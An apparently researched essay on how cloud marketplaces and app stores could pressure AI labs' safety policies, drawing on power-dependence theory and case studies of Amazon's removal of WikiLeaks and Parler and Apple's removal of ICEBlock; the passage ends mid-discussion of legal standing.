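# Cloud Platforms, App Stores and the Independence of AI Lab Safety Policy

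## How AI models reach their users, and who can interrupt the sale

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Two of the largest are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their models need more computing power than most customers own, so customers usually send requests over the internet to a data centre, which returns the model's answers. Labs sell some of this access themselves and some through the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Hyperscalers rent out computers and run cloud marketplaces, where businesses can buy and run other companies' models. On phones, the labs' apps reach users through Apple's App Store and Google Play. Cloud marketplaces and app stores are both distribution platforms, meaning that they deliver a lab's product to people who did not buy it from the lab's own website.

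Governments both buy from and regulate the companies behind these platforms. An official who objects to a lab's product or rules can therefore approach either the lab or the company that carries the product. How much that company can do depends on who holds the contract, who runs the model and who collects the money.

### One request, three routes

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to summarise claims letters. Its software sends the model each letter with a short instruction, and the model returns a summary.

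In a direct sale, the insurer opens an account with the lab and connects its software to the lab's programming interface. For Claude, the contract is Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reprints the August 2025 version in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The insurer agrees to follow Anthropic's usage policy, to use the service only in supported countries, and to answer reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the model. Anthropic runs the model, sends the bill, and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic may also suspend the service, without liability for the customer's losses, if a vendor cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide it. That vendor could be the cloud company whose computers Anthropic rents.

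The insurer may already keep its records with Amazon and prefer to buy the model there, through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's marketplace for models. A purchase from an outside seller involves three agreements instead of one: the buyer's agreement with AWS, the buyer's licence from the seller, and the Marketplace Seller Terms between AWS and the seller. The seller and the company that operates the service vary from model to model.

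| What the insurer buys | Seller | Operator of the service | Sender of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |
| Meta's, Mistral's and OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, outside AWS's boundary | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's computers or its own infrastructure | Microsoft |

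Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* presents the third arrangement as the way to get every new feature the day it is released, and Bedrock as the better fit for companies that must keep their data inside Amazon's systems. On Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic operates the service whichever computers it runs on, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the newer Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Anthropic remains the seller.

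In every row the cloud company sends the bill, which is much of the appeal for the buyer. Large businesses often promise a cloud company a minimum amount of spending over several years. Amazon sells OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at OpenAI's own prices and counts the purchases toward such commitments (Amazon, 2026). The insurer would pay the same rate either way, but on Bedrock it uses money it has already promised to spend and keeps its existing log-ins and audit records. It could still switch to buying directly, but that would be a nuisance because it would have to approve a new contract and vet a new supplier.

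An employee of the insurer might instead paste a letter into the lab's phone app. The model still runs on servers that the lab owns or rents, and the lab's terms still apply. A personal account falls under consumer terms, which Anthropic keeps separate from its commercial terms, while an account bought by the employer falls under the employer's contract. The app store reviews the app, delivers it and its updates, and usually bills users for subscriptions bought in the app, keeping a commission. The store collects nothing if the employer has paid the lab for staff accounts. Removing the app from the store stops new downloads and updates, but the store has no control over the model, and the employee can normally open the same service in a browser.

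### Dependence for customers and dependence for computers

A lab may rely on a hyperscaler to reach customers, to obtain computing power, or both. If a hyperscaler that the lab relies on to reach customers stops selling its model, this hurts the businesses that bought the model there but doesn't affect customers who buy directly from the lab. The harm to the lab depends on the share of its revenue that comes through that cloud.

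Computing power differs from a sales channel because the same rented machines may serve direct customers, app users and marketplace buyers. A lab could take all its products off Amazon's marketplace and still use Amazon's computers to serve its direct customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few firms can afford to build. It gives OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples.

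A distribution chokepoint is a platform whose withdrawal would cut a lab off from many customers it could not quickly reach another way. The term covers only access to customers. Even a cloud with a large share of a lab's sales is a weak chokepoint if its buyers can sign up directly with the lab within a day. A smaller cloud may be a strong one if it alone has clearance to handle a government's secret data.

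### What it means for a safety policy to be independent

A lab's safety policy is its rules on who may use a model, for what and with which safeguards, and on when the lab releases or withdraws it. It includes the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. Policy independence is how close a lab's safety policy is to the one it would set if the platform had no power over the lab.

Applying that definition means comparing the lab's actual policy with the one it would have written if its access to customers and computers had been secure, a policy nobody can observe. A lab that refuses a platform's demand has kept its independence, even if it loses its listing as a result. If a lab drops a rule a week after the platform complains, it has probably lost some independence, unless it already planned to drop the rule. Drafts and announcements from before the complaint may show whether it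 did. If the lab changes the rule for one cloud's customers but keeps it for direct customers, the cloud is the likelier cause. Restoring the rule once the pressure ends also suggests that the platform caused the change.

Independence is different from safety. A platform reduces a lab's independence whether it pushes the lab to allow uses it had forbidden or to add safeguards it had not wanted, even though the added safeguards may leave the public better off. A government order addressed to the lab itself also limits the lab's freedom, but it is not evidence of a platform's power, because it would apply even if the lab sold everything through its own website.

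### Five levers

AWS publishes its terms for ordinary customers, which show fairly precisely what a platform can do. A lab's own agreement with Amazon may well differ.

A platform can remove a lab's product from sale. Under the service terms AWS published in May 2026, it may withdraw a marketplace listing, including one for a model that an outside company sells on Bedrock, without prior notice to the buyer. It may also discontinue the Claude Platform on AWS at any time, with notice "where practicable". A separate clause covers material that customers, including labs, store on Amazon's computers. If AWS reasonably believes that this material breaks the law or AWS's own rules, it ordinarily gives the customer two business days to remove it. But AWS may act without warning in line with a "judicial, regulatory or other governmental order or request", and a request need not have legal force. Lawyers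 call informal government pressure on a private intermediary to act against someone else jawboning.

A cloud platform can keep offering a model but restrict it to some customers. Amazon bars police departments from using the face-comparison feature of Rekognition, its own image-analysis service, in criminal investigations, except to identify or find missing persons. A similar restriction on a lab's model would change who could buy it without changing the text of the lab's usage policy.

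A cloud platform that sells a lab's model can fail to pass on the lab's terms. A term that a seller must impose on its own suppliers or customers is called a flow-down. Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so it binds customers to its usage policy directly. Where AWS is the seller, the developer's rules bind the customer only if AWS attaches them. AWS attaches OpenAI's usage policy to gpt-oss, a family of models whose trained parameters OpenAI has published. For Mistral's models, it attaches terms on ownership, liability and copyright claims but no list of forbidden uses, so the customer's use is limited by the law and AWS's own Responsible AI Policy. Mistral may be content with that, but a lab that cares about its list of forbidden uses would want to know who writes the sales contract.

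A platform can tell a government what it has learned. A company that runs a model, or only bills for it, knows who the buyers are and how much they use. AWS automatically checks Bedrock for breaches of its own rules and the model providers' rules, and reserves the right to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. The lab may see less than the platform does, although AWS now gives access to certain models only if customers' data is shared with the models' providers. A platform may also learn about the model itself, such as a flaw in its safeguards, and pass that on.

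Lastly, a cloud company can change price or capacity. Bedrock customers can reserve processing capacity for a fixed term, and AWS may change the price of new reservations or stop offering them at any time. A lab that rents computers faces the same risk on a larger scale. A price rise can also cut off the lab's customers, as a removal would, since Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer when serving that customer would materially raise its costs. This kind of pressure is the hardest to trace because cloud companies change prices often and rarely give a reason that anyone could test.

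### Power as the other party's dependence

A contractual right to interrupt a lab's sales gives a platform little power if the lab can easily withstand the interruption. The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the standard way of thinking about this in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to treating power as something that a person or group has, and argued that it is a property of a relation and "resides implicitly in the other's dependency".

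Call the platform A and the lab B. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A can help it get, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, once one counts the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson set the two equal, in both directions:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

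Emerson left the exact form of the dependence function to empirical study, so his equations give directions but no quantities. In them, each side depends on the other. A cloud company depends on Anthropic if its customers would leave if Claude disappeared. Emerson measured one side's advantage as the difference between the two sides' power over each other.

He used the same scheme to derive four ways an unequal relation can move toward balance. A lab can care less about the customers the platform brings, cultivate other sellers, become more valuable to the platform, or join with other labs so that the platform has no substitute to turn to. OpenAI's recent history fits the search for other sellers. Its frontier models became generally available on Bedrock one month after it revised an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability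 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Emerson distinguished these four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until giving way no longer hurts. Cost reduction leaves that party just as dependent and just as vulnerable to the next demand. It also makes the pressure harder to detect, because a lab that gave up a safeguard under pressure may come to think the safeguard was never needed, and its staff will then sincerely say that the decision was theirs.

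Emerson pointed out that power is visible only when A makes a demand that goes against B's wishes, and any measure of it must rely on changes in B's conduct that can be attributed to the demand. A lab that has never received a demand may be free of the platform, or it may have written its rules to avoid provoking one. The record of public disputes will include almost no cases of the second kind, so it probably understates how much platforms matter.

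### Cutting off and watching

Emerson's equations describe two parties, but pressure through a platform often involves a third, the government behind it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explained how states exploit private networks. They argued that networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. Its founders wanted something faster than the telegram and telex and were not thinking about sanctions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

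A state with authority over such a hub can deny others the use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The latter is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. Both effects require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. The United States and its allies could do both to users of SWIFT. In internet communications, according to Farrell and Newman, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but had no institutions for requiring them to cut other countries off.

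The theory was about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) restated it for any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which includes a cloud company acting on its own behalf. Four of the five levers fit the theory. Removal, restriction and changes of capacity are ways of cutting off access, and telling a government relies on information gained by watching. The fifth, failing to pass on the lab's terms, fits neither category because the customer keeps using the model without being bound by the lab's rules, a danger that hardly arises with bank messages.

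A more serious doubt is whether these platforms are hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense, which covers intermediaries that are extremely difficult to avoid and excludes ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers. A model sold through several clouds and the lab's own website may be closer to such a market than to SWIFT. There is little doubt that the United States has jurisdiction, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple are all American companies. It is still unclear whether American law gives officials the authority to make a platform act, and how often platforms act without being legally compelled.

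### The case for putting platforms to work

Some researchers regard a cloud company's power over labs as an opportunity. Heim and colleagues note that regulators know about advanced AI mostly what developers choose to report, and that developers have growing reasons to distort those reports. They suggest that companies supplying computing power could help by securing models against theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verifying what customers tell regulators, and enforcing rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model. Governments already require similar work from banks, which must check their customers' identities and stop illicit transfers, and from airlines, which must keep passenger records and refuse boarding in specified cases.

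They also thought the proposal technically feasible. From billing data and basic measurements of its hardware, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the job uses. It cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Their main example was Executive Order 14110, under which the Biden administration had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal is now historical, but the argument for it does not depend on the order.

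If the argument is right, perfect policy independence would be a bad thing, since it would leave each lab as the sole judge of its own conduct. But the argument is only a limited defence of what platforms do. Heim and colleagues wrote about computing power and excluded ready-made model services, the kind Bedrock sells, from their definition, though they allowed that the same methods might help there. More importantly, they wanted providers to have legal obligations, with rules that a lab could read in advance, and a phone call from an official to a cloud executive offers neither. A cloud company is also not an obviously neutral inspector when it sells its own models or has a close partnership with the lab, as they acknowledged.

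Much therefore turns on the particulars of each dispute, and six questions bring them out.

1. **Who asked?** It may have been a government, a customer, or the platform for reasons of its own. If a government went straight to the lab, the platform's power has not been put to the test.
2. **Who acted?** A platform that removes a product has used a lever. A lab that changes its rules before the platform does anything may have yielded to the mere prospect.
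3. **On what legal basis?** The answer may be a statute, a court order, a clause in a contract, or nothing beyond a request. Heim and colleagues' argument covers only action under a legal duty.
4. **With how much notice?** Thirty days may be enough to move a customer to another seller. A few hours will not be, even where another seller exists.
5. **What policy changed?** A lab can lose sales without altering a word of its safety policy. Where the policy did change, it matters whether it became looser or tighter, and for which customers.
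6. **What other route existed?** This is Emerson's question about alternatives, and the answer must count the cost of switching. For a government agency that can use only approved suppliers, a lab's public website may be no alternative at all.

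## Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks and Parler from its cloud

Before AI labs sold models through clouds, Amazon stopped renting computers to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, in December 2010 and to Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, in January 2021. Both ran their own services on Amazon's computers, as a lab does when it serves its direct customers from a rented data centre. Their cases therefore show what happens when a platform takes away a customer's computers, which is more drastic than ending a marketplace listing.

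### WikiLeaks, November and December 2010

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing American embassy cables from a collection of more than 250,000. Within hours, attackers were flooding its website with traffic. The Associated Press (2010) reported that WikiLeaks moved to Amazon's self-service servers because the attacks made the site hard to reach through its Swedish host, Bahnhof. Amazon's cloud was big enough to absorb such attacks, and AWS did not vet customers before they signed up.

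On Tuesday, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Senator Joe Lieberman, contacted Amazon after reading press reports that it was hosting WikiLeaks. According to CT Mirror (2010), the staff asked an Amazon press secretary several questions, including "Are there plans to take the site down?" Amazon called back on Wednesday morning to say that WikiLeaks was gone. The site was unavailable for hours that day before it returned to Bahnhof.

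Lieberman announced the removal the same day in a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*. He called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately, and promised to ask Amazon what it would do to keep stolen classified material off its services. This public call came after the removal, since his statement opens with the news that Amazon had already acted. Only the staff's questions came before it. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler reverses this order in *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), where he presents the removal as a response to the call.

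Amazon gave its own explanation the next day, in a statement that Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reprinted. It denied that the decision was prompted by a government inquiry or by the attacks, which it said it had fended off. It said WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms, including those that required customers to own or control the rights to their content and prohibited content that would injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks clearly had no rights to the cables and could not have redacted 250,000 documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them. WikiLeaks answered on Twitter, "It is one thing to be cowardly. Another to lie about it," as *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reported.

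The argument about redaction was weaker than it sounded, because WikiLeaks had released only 272 cables by 30 November. Amazon may have thought the number was much higher, which was a common mistake. Benkler checked 111 American newspaper stories that mentioned the number of cables and found that 68 wrongly said WikiLeaks had released thousands or all of them.

EveryDNS, which directed visitors from wikileaks.org to the site's servers, stopped doing so and said that attacks on WikiLeaks were harming its other customers. WikiLeaks was soon back at a Swiss address, wikileaks.ch, with its files on servers in Sweden and France. The French industry minister then urged internet companies not to host the cables. Two days later the French host, OVH, went offline, and the cables moved to a server belonging to Sweden's Pirate Party, where further attacks did little to disrupt them.

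### Did the senator's staff cause the removal?

The main evidence suggesting that the committee's call led Amazon to remove the site is the timing. Amazon acted within a day of being asked whether it planned to take the site down, and it reported the result to the people who had asked. But the press reports that alerted the committee could also have alerted Amazon's lawyers. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded that it was impossible to know whether the call directly caused the decision.

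Amazon's denial does not settle the matter either, because even if a breach of contract gave it the right to remove WikiLeaks, the committee's call could still have been its reason for using that right that morning. AWS did not screen customers, so something had to draw its attention to this one, and a question from a Senate committee is hard for a company to ignore. More likely than not, the inquiry at least hastened the removal. Records of what Amazon had decided before the call would be much better evidence than the terms it cited afterwards.

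Benkler was more concerned that the arrangement allowed material to be removed without court review. American courts almost never let the government stop a publication in advance, so an official order to remove the cables would very probably have failed. Amazon decided, as an official would have had to, that the material was harmful and should come down, but no court could review that decision because Amazon was a private company acting without an order. Benkler did not think the administration had coordinated the companies. They seem to have reacted to the same signals.

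PayPal responded to such a signal by enforcing a stricter position than the government had put in writing. It suspended WikiLeaks' account on 4 December, and an executive explained that the State Department had deemed WikiLeaks' activities illegal in a letter. The letter actually said that someone had illegally provided the documents to WikiLeaks, and did not call publishing them a crime. MasterCard and Visa cut off payments over the next three days.

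### Parler, January 2021

Parler had been an AWS customer since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by early 2021. It preferred to remove as few posts as possible, and generally acted only after someone objected to a post. From November 2020, AWS periodically alerted it to posts that broke AWS's rules. Parler's *Complaint* (2021), filed in a Washington state court, claims that Parler removed these posts quickly and that AWS was still trying to sell it more services in mid-December. AWS told a federal court that it had repeatedly raised its concerns and that Parler had responded slowly and inadequately.

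On Wednesday 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. AWS forwarded Parler a general complaint about its content that day. According to Parler, AWS described the matter as "resolved" on Thursday.

On Friday, Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and people rushed to install Parler, expecting him to move there. Google removed Parler from its Play Store. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. AWS sent it 75 posts that appeared to encourage violence, and Parler says it promptly deleted them all.

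On Saturday, AWS sent Parler 33 more posts, which Parler says it also deleted, and Apple removed the app. At 5:19 that evening, Seattle time, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. on Sunday, less than 31 hours later. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". It offered to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. BuzzFeed published the letter within the hour, and Parler later accused AWS of leaking it. Parler went offline shortly after midnight on Monday 11 January.

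### What the contract allowed

Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to put things right. Four provisions of AWS's customer agreement mattered, as the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) set out:

- **Section 4.2** required Parler to "ensure" that its content, and its users' use of that content, followed AWS's policies. One of those policies banned material that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable".
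- **Section 6** let AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if AWS determined that the customer was in breach.
- **Section 7.2(b)(i)** let either side terminate the agreement if the other committed a material breach and failed to cure it within 30 days of notice.
- **Section 7.2(b)(ii)** let AWS terminate immediately upon notice whenever it had the right to suspend under Section 6.

Parler relied on the 30-day provision and, in its first lawsuit, never mentioned the provision immediately after it. Parler addressed that next provision in its later complaint, arguing that if any breach allowed immediate termination, AWS would never need to wait 30 days and the 30-day provision would be pointless. That argument is only half right, because the 30-day provision still binds customers, who have no power to suspend AWS and must give it 30 days to fix a breach. On AWS's reading, the contract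 protects AWS from sudden termination far better than it protects the customer.

Parler's stronger argument concerned the word "ensure". No social network can stop every forbidden post before it appears. If a single such post is a breach, every network that AWS hosts is always in breach, and AWS can choose when to enforce the rule. Parler argued that AWS had known since 2018 how Parler moderated posts and had accepted its methods until that weekend.

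### Why the court refused to restore the service

Parler sued on the day it went offline and asked for a preliminary injunction that would make AWS restore the service while the case continued. To get one, a party must show that it is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that fairness between the parties favours an injunction, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Courts in the western states also accept serious questions about the merits instead of likely success, if the hardship to the party asking would sharply outweigh the hardship to the other side. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January, finding that Parler had met neither version of the test.

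Parler had not denied being in breach. It acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence", and blamed the surge of new users. Parler also made an antitrust claim that AWS had acted to help Twitter, but the court found no evidence of an agreement between the two companies. AWS had signed a contract with Twitter in December, but an executive swore that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed and so could not have suspended it. A third claim, wrongful interference with Parler's business, failed because Parler offered little beyond speculation that AWS had acted improperly.

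Rothstein accepted that the threat of going out of business can be irreparable harm, but Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of the damage. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content two weeks after the riot. The case did not involve free speech rights, because the First Amendment restrains governments and AWS is a private company.

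The ruling was a prediction of the case's outcome, made before either side could demand evidence from the other, and it did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler dropped the federal case on 2 March and filed the state complaint the same day, adding claims of defamation and unfair trade practices. Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services, Files New State* reported that Amazon moved the new case to federal court. In September 2021 Rothstein sent it back to the county court, according to The Chronicle. No reported judgment appears to have settled whether Amazon broke the contract.

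### Who wanted Parler gone

There is much less evidence of government pressure in Parler's case than in WikiLeaks's. Parler blamed its removal on Amazon's business with Twitter, pressure from Amazon employees, and a wish among large technology companies to please the incoming Biden administration. In its detailed account of that week, Parler did not mention a request to Amazon from any official, though it had every reason to if it knew of one. Donald Trump, whose followers were moving to Parler in large numbers, was still president at the time.

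Amazon may still have acted with the next administration in mind. A company can try to please officials who have asked for nothing, and Emerson's account of power explains why this would be hard to detect. But Parler's evidence was largely campaign donations and technology employees who joined Biden's transition team. This shows political sympathy but gives little reason to think anyone made a demand. In the WikiLeaks case, the record identifies the committee involved, the date of the call and the question asked.

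Amazon justified both removals in much the same way, by citing broad terms that each customer had arguably broken. Outsiders can tell almost nothing from such a justification about whether a government was involved.

### Enforcing the rules when everyone else does

Amazon's defence is strong where the content is violent, because a host that knowingly keeps serving calls for violence is helping to spread them. Rothstein thought an injunction would interfere with AWS's efforts to prevent this, and that Parler's promise of a better moderation system was inadequate while the system was unfinished. Parler replied that other social networks were no better, pointing out that "Hang Mike Pence" had trended on Twitter on 8 January and that prosecutors' documents on the riot mentioned Facebook far more often than any other social network. This is a fair complaint about the industry, but it does little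 to weaken AWS's defence because AWS was not hosting Twitter's feed.

The harder objection is that the removals together cut off alternatives that each would have left open on its own. If only Apple and Google had acted, people could have used Parler in a browser. If only AWS had acted, Parler could have looked for another host while its app stayed in the stores. Instead, it lost both stores and its host within about three days, and the suppliers of its text messaging and log-in services left too. PYMNTS reported that at least six large hosting providers turned it down.

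The riot gave all the companies the same reason to act at once, so they did not need to conspire to produce this result. A business that usually has half a dozen possible hosts may have none when it needs one, because whatever made the first company refuse also worries the others.

After Amazon removed WikiLeaks, the internet researcher Ethan Zuckerman (2010) warned that customers refused by the largest hosts would end up with smaller ones that might charge more and be less able to withstand attacks. His warning partly held for Parler, which eventually moved to SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles, and for a time relied on a Russian-owned firm for protection against attacks.

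### How long it took to come back

| What the customer lost | Lost on | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks' hosting on Amazon | 1 December 2010 | Within hours, at Bahnhof |
| Parler's hosting on Amazon | 11 January 2021 | 15 February 2021, at SkySilk |
| Parler's place in Apple's App Store | 9 January 2021 | 17 May 2021 |
| Parler's place in Google Play | 8 January 2021 | 2 September 2022 |

WikiLeaks got back online quickly because it mostly needed to copy files to another server, and its previous host took it back. Parler had to move a working service with millions of accounts. Its chief executive, John Matze, first expected to be offline for up to a week. He later said that recovery would be difficult because the site had depended so heavily on Amazon's engineering and because Amazon's action had put off other suppliers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler* reported.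 Parler called its dependence on Amazon's engineering "vendor lock" and accused AWS of encouraging it by selling tools that worked only on AWS's own cloud.

The app stores took longer to readmit Parler, and they got it to change its rules. The version that returned to Apple's store blocked posts that Parler classed as hate, but people could still see them on its website. Since this rule applied only in the Apple version, it very probably came from Apple. AWS's influence is harder to judge. Parler came back in February with automated screening for violent posts, but says it was already testing such a system in 2020. It also says that it offered to use Amazon's own moderation software and that AWS declined. If so, AWS wanted Parler gone, whereas Apple was willing to readmit it on certain conditions.

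### From a website to an AI lab

An AI lab in Parler's position would find it harder to change hosts. Parler needed ordinary servers, which are plentiful, and its main problems were its software and the reluctance of other hosts. A lab serving a frontier model needs large numbers of specialised chips, and a willing host may already have promised all its chips to others. The lab's business customers might then have to approve the new host before sending it their data, whereas Parler's users only had to log in again. Moving within five weeks would be fast under those conditions, unless the lab already had spare capacity on another cloud.

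The standard contract would offer the lab little protection. Some of the lab's users will always misuse the model, just as some of Parler's users posted threats, so a strict reading of "ensure" would put the lab in constant breach as well. A lawsuit would probably not restore the lab's access to the computers in time. Parler waited ten days for a ruling and lost, partly because money could largely compensate for its losses. The same seems true of a lab's lost sales.

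Parler is a poor comparison for a large AI lab because it was a much less valuable customer. It had about 30 employees in 2020, and AWS was taking in tens of billions of dollars a year, so Amazon could drop it at little cost. A large lab rents a huge amount of computing and supplies models that the cloud company's other customers want to buy. It can therefore negotiate longer notice and narrower grounds for suspension. A weekend shutdown is unlikely because the cloud company would lose a great deal by using even the rights it kept. If the company objected to a lab's rules, it would have good reason to start by privately asking for changes, backed by a threat it hoped not to carry out.

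## Apps removed from Apple's and Google's stores at governments' request

In most countries, iPhone users can get apps only from Apple's store, while Android users can also install them from outside Google's. A government that wants an app removed may therefore need to persuade only one or two companies. Apple and Google removed Parler from their stores in January 2021 without any known request from an official. In October 2025, the US attorney general said on television that she had requested an app's removal.

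### ICEBlock, April to October 2025

ICEBlock let iPhone users mark on a map where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, and it alerted other users nearby. Users could describe the agents' vehicles or clothing but could not post photos or video. The developer, Joshua Aaron, has since sued, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) among his lawyers. According to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), the app was in Apple's store by April 2025 and had about 20,000 users in late June. CNN featured it on 30 June, and by October more than a million people had signed up.

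Officials first pressured Aaron himself, but he kept the app running. On the day of the CNN feature, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said the app looked like obstruction of justice. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, warned Aaron to "watch out" and said his app was not protected speech. In July, the Justice Department dismissed Aaron's wife, who had been a forensic accountant there for more than a decade, after asking about her connection to the app, according to a letter to Apple from Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee (Raskin, 2026).

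Officials had threatened ICEBlock's developer for three months without getting the app removed. On 2 October, Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it the same day, and within a day it had also removed similar apps, including Red Dot, DeICER and Eyes Up.

### Apple's reasons

Apple said publicly that law enforcement had told it about "safety risks associated with ICEBlock" (statement reprinted in Tsai, 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*). It told the developers that their apps broke guideline 1.1.1, which forbids "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", especially if it could harm a targeted group. The guideline appears to be aimed at bigotry, and Apple had to treat immigration agents as the targeted group to apply it.

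In July 2026, Apple gave Raskin a fuller explanation, saying the removals followed concerns about agents' safety, including the administration's, after a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). The attack, on 24 September 2025, killed two detainees. A House committee later wrote that the gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents beforehand, according to Stocktwits' *Committee On Homeland Security Send Letters To Apple, Google*.

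Three facts suggest that the government's demand mattered more to Apple than the shooting did. Apple left the apps up for eight days after the attack and removed ICEBlock on the day Bondi's department called. ICEBlock could have been little help in attacking a government office, whose address does not change. Apple also removed Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations that, according to its developer, gives no live locations and checks submissions before publishing them. Still, a company may reasonably reconsider an app after such an attack, and Apple's objection to helping people avoid the police was not entirely new. In 2011, after complaints from senators, it adopted a rule against apps that crowdsource the locations of drink-driving checkpoints.

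Raskin added that Apple Maps and Waze let drivers report police, that Apple had approved all the removed apps, and that no users had reported concerns to Apple about the apps' effect on agents' safety. All but one of the developers appealed unsuccessfully. In September 2026, Raskin wrote to Apple again to challenge its explanation (Mendes, 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*).

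Apple also had reason to avoid a conflict with the Justice Department, which had been suing it since 2024, alleging that it had monopolised the smartphone market. No public evidence links that lawsuit to ICEBlock, but Apple would have known what the department could do without being threatened.

### Google's handling of similar apps

Google never carried ICEBlock, which Aaron had made only for the iPhone. It did remove some similar apps that October, including Red Dot, but said that they broke its rules and that the Justice Department had not contacted it. On 8 October Bondi claimed that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. She was wrong about Google and ICEBlock, and if Google's account is right, she was claiming credit for removals her department had not requested.

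Her boast about Apple therefore needs support from other evidence. Apple's notice to Aaron provides some, because it cited communications with law enforcement. Google's conduct is harder to interpret. The company may have reacted to the shooting, to Apple's decision, or to the prospect of a call like the one Apple had received. Google did not remove every such app, and Eyes Up stayed on Google Play.

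### What American courts count as coercion

The First Amendment does not bind Apple, just as it did not bind AWS, so a developer who sues over jawboning must show that Apple's decision was in effect the government's. The Supreme Court first addressed this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).

Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, and the state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court looked at how the system worked in practice and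 ruled for the publishers. It reasoned that people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) set the current test. Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise or try to persuade, but they break the law if their conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood to convey a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. Courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the intermediary, whether the intermediary perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

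By this test, the word "demanding" helps Aaron, as does an attorney general's power to investigate and sue. His lawyer, Noam Biale, called Bondi's statement "an admission that she engaged in coercion" (Michigan Public, 2025). That overstates it, because a demand is not in itself a threat and nobody has published what her department told Apple. The administration argues that Aaron has not identified any statement that Apple could reasonably have taken as a threat.

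### Why causation is hard to prove

Even a developer who can show a threat may lose for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order against the defendant would probably remedy. When a platform removed the app at an official's request, it is hard for the developer to show that the official caused the injury or that an order against the official would probably remedy it.

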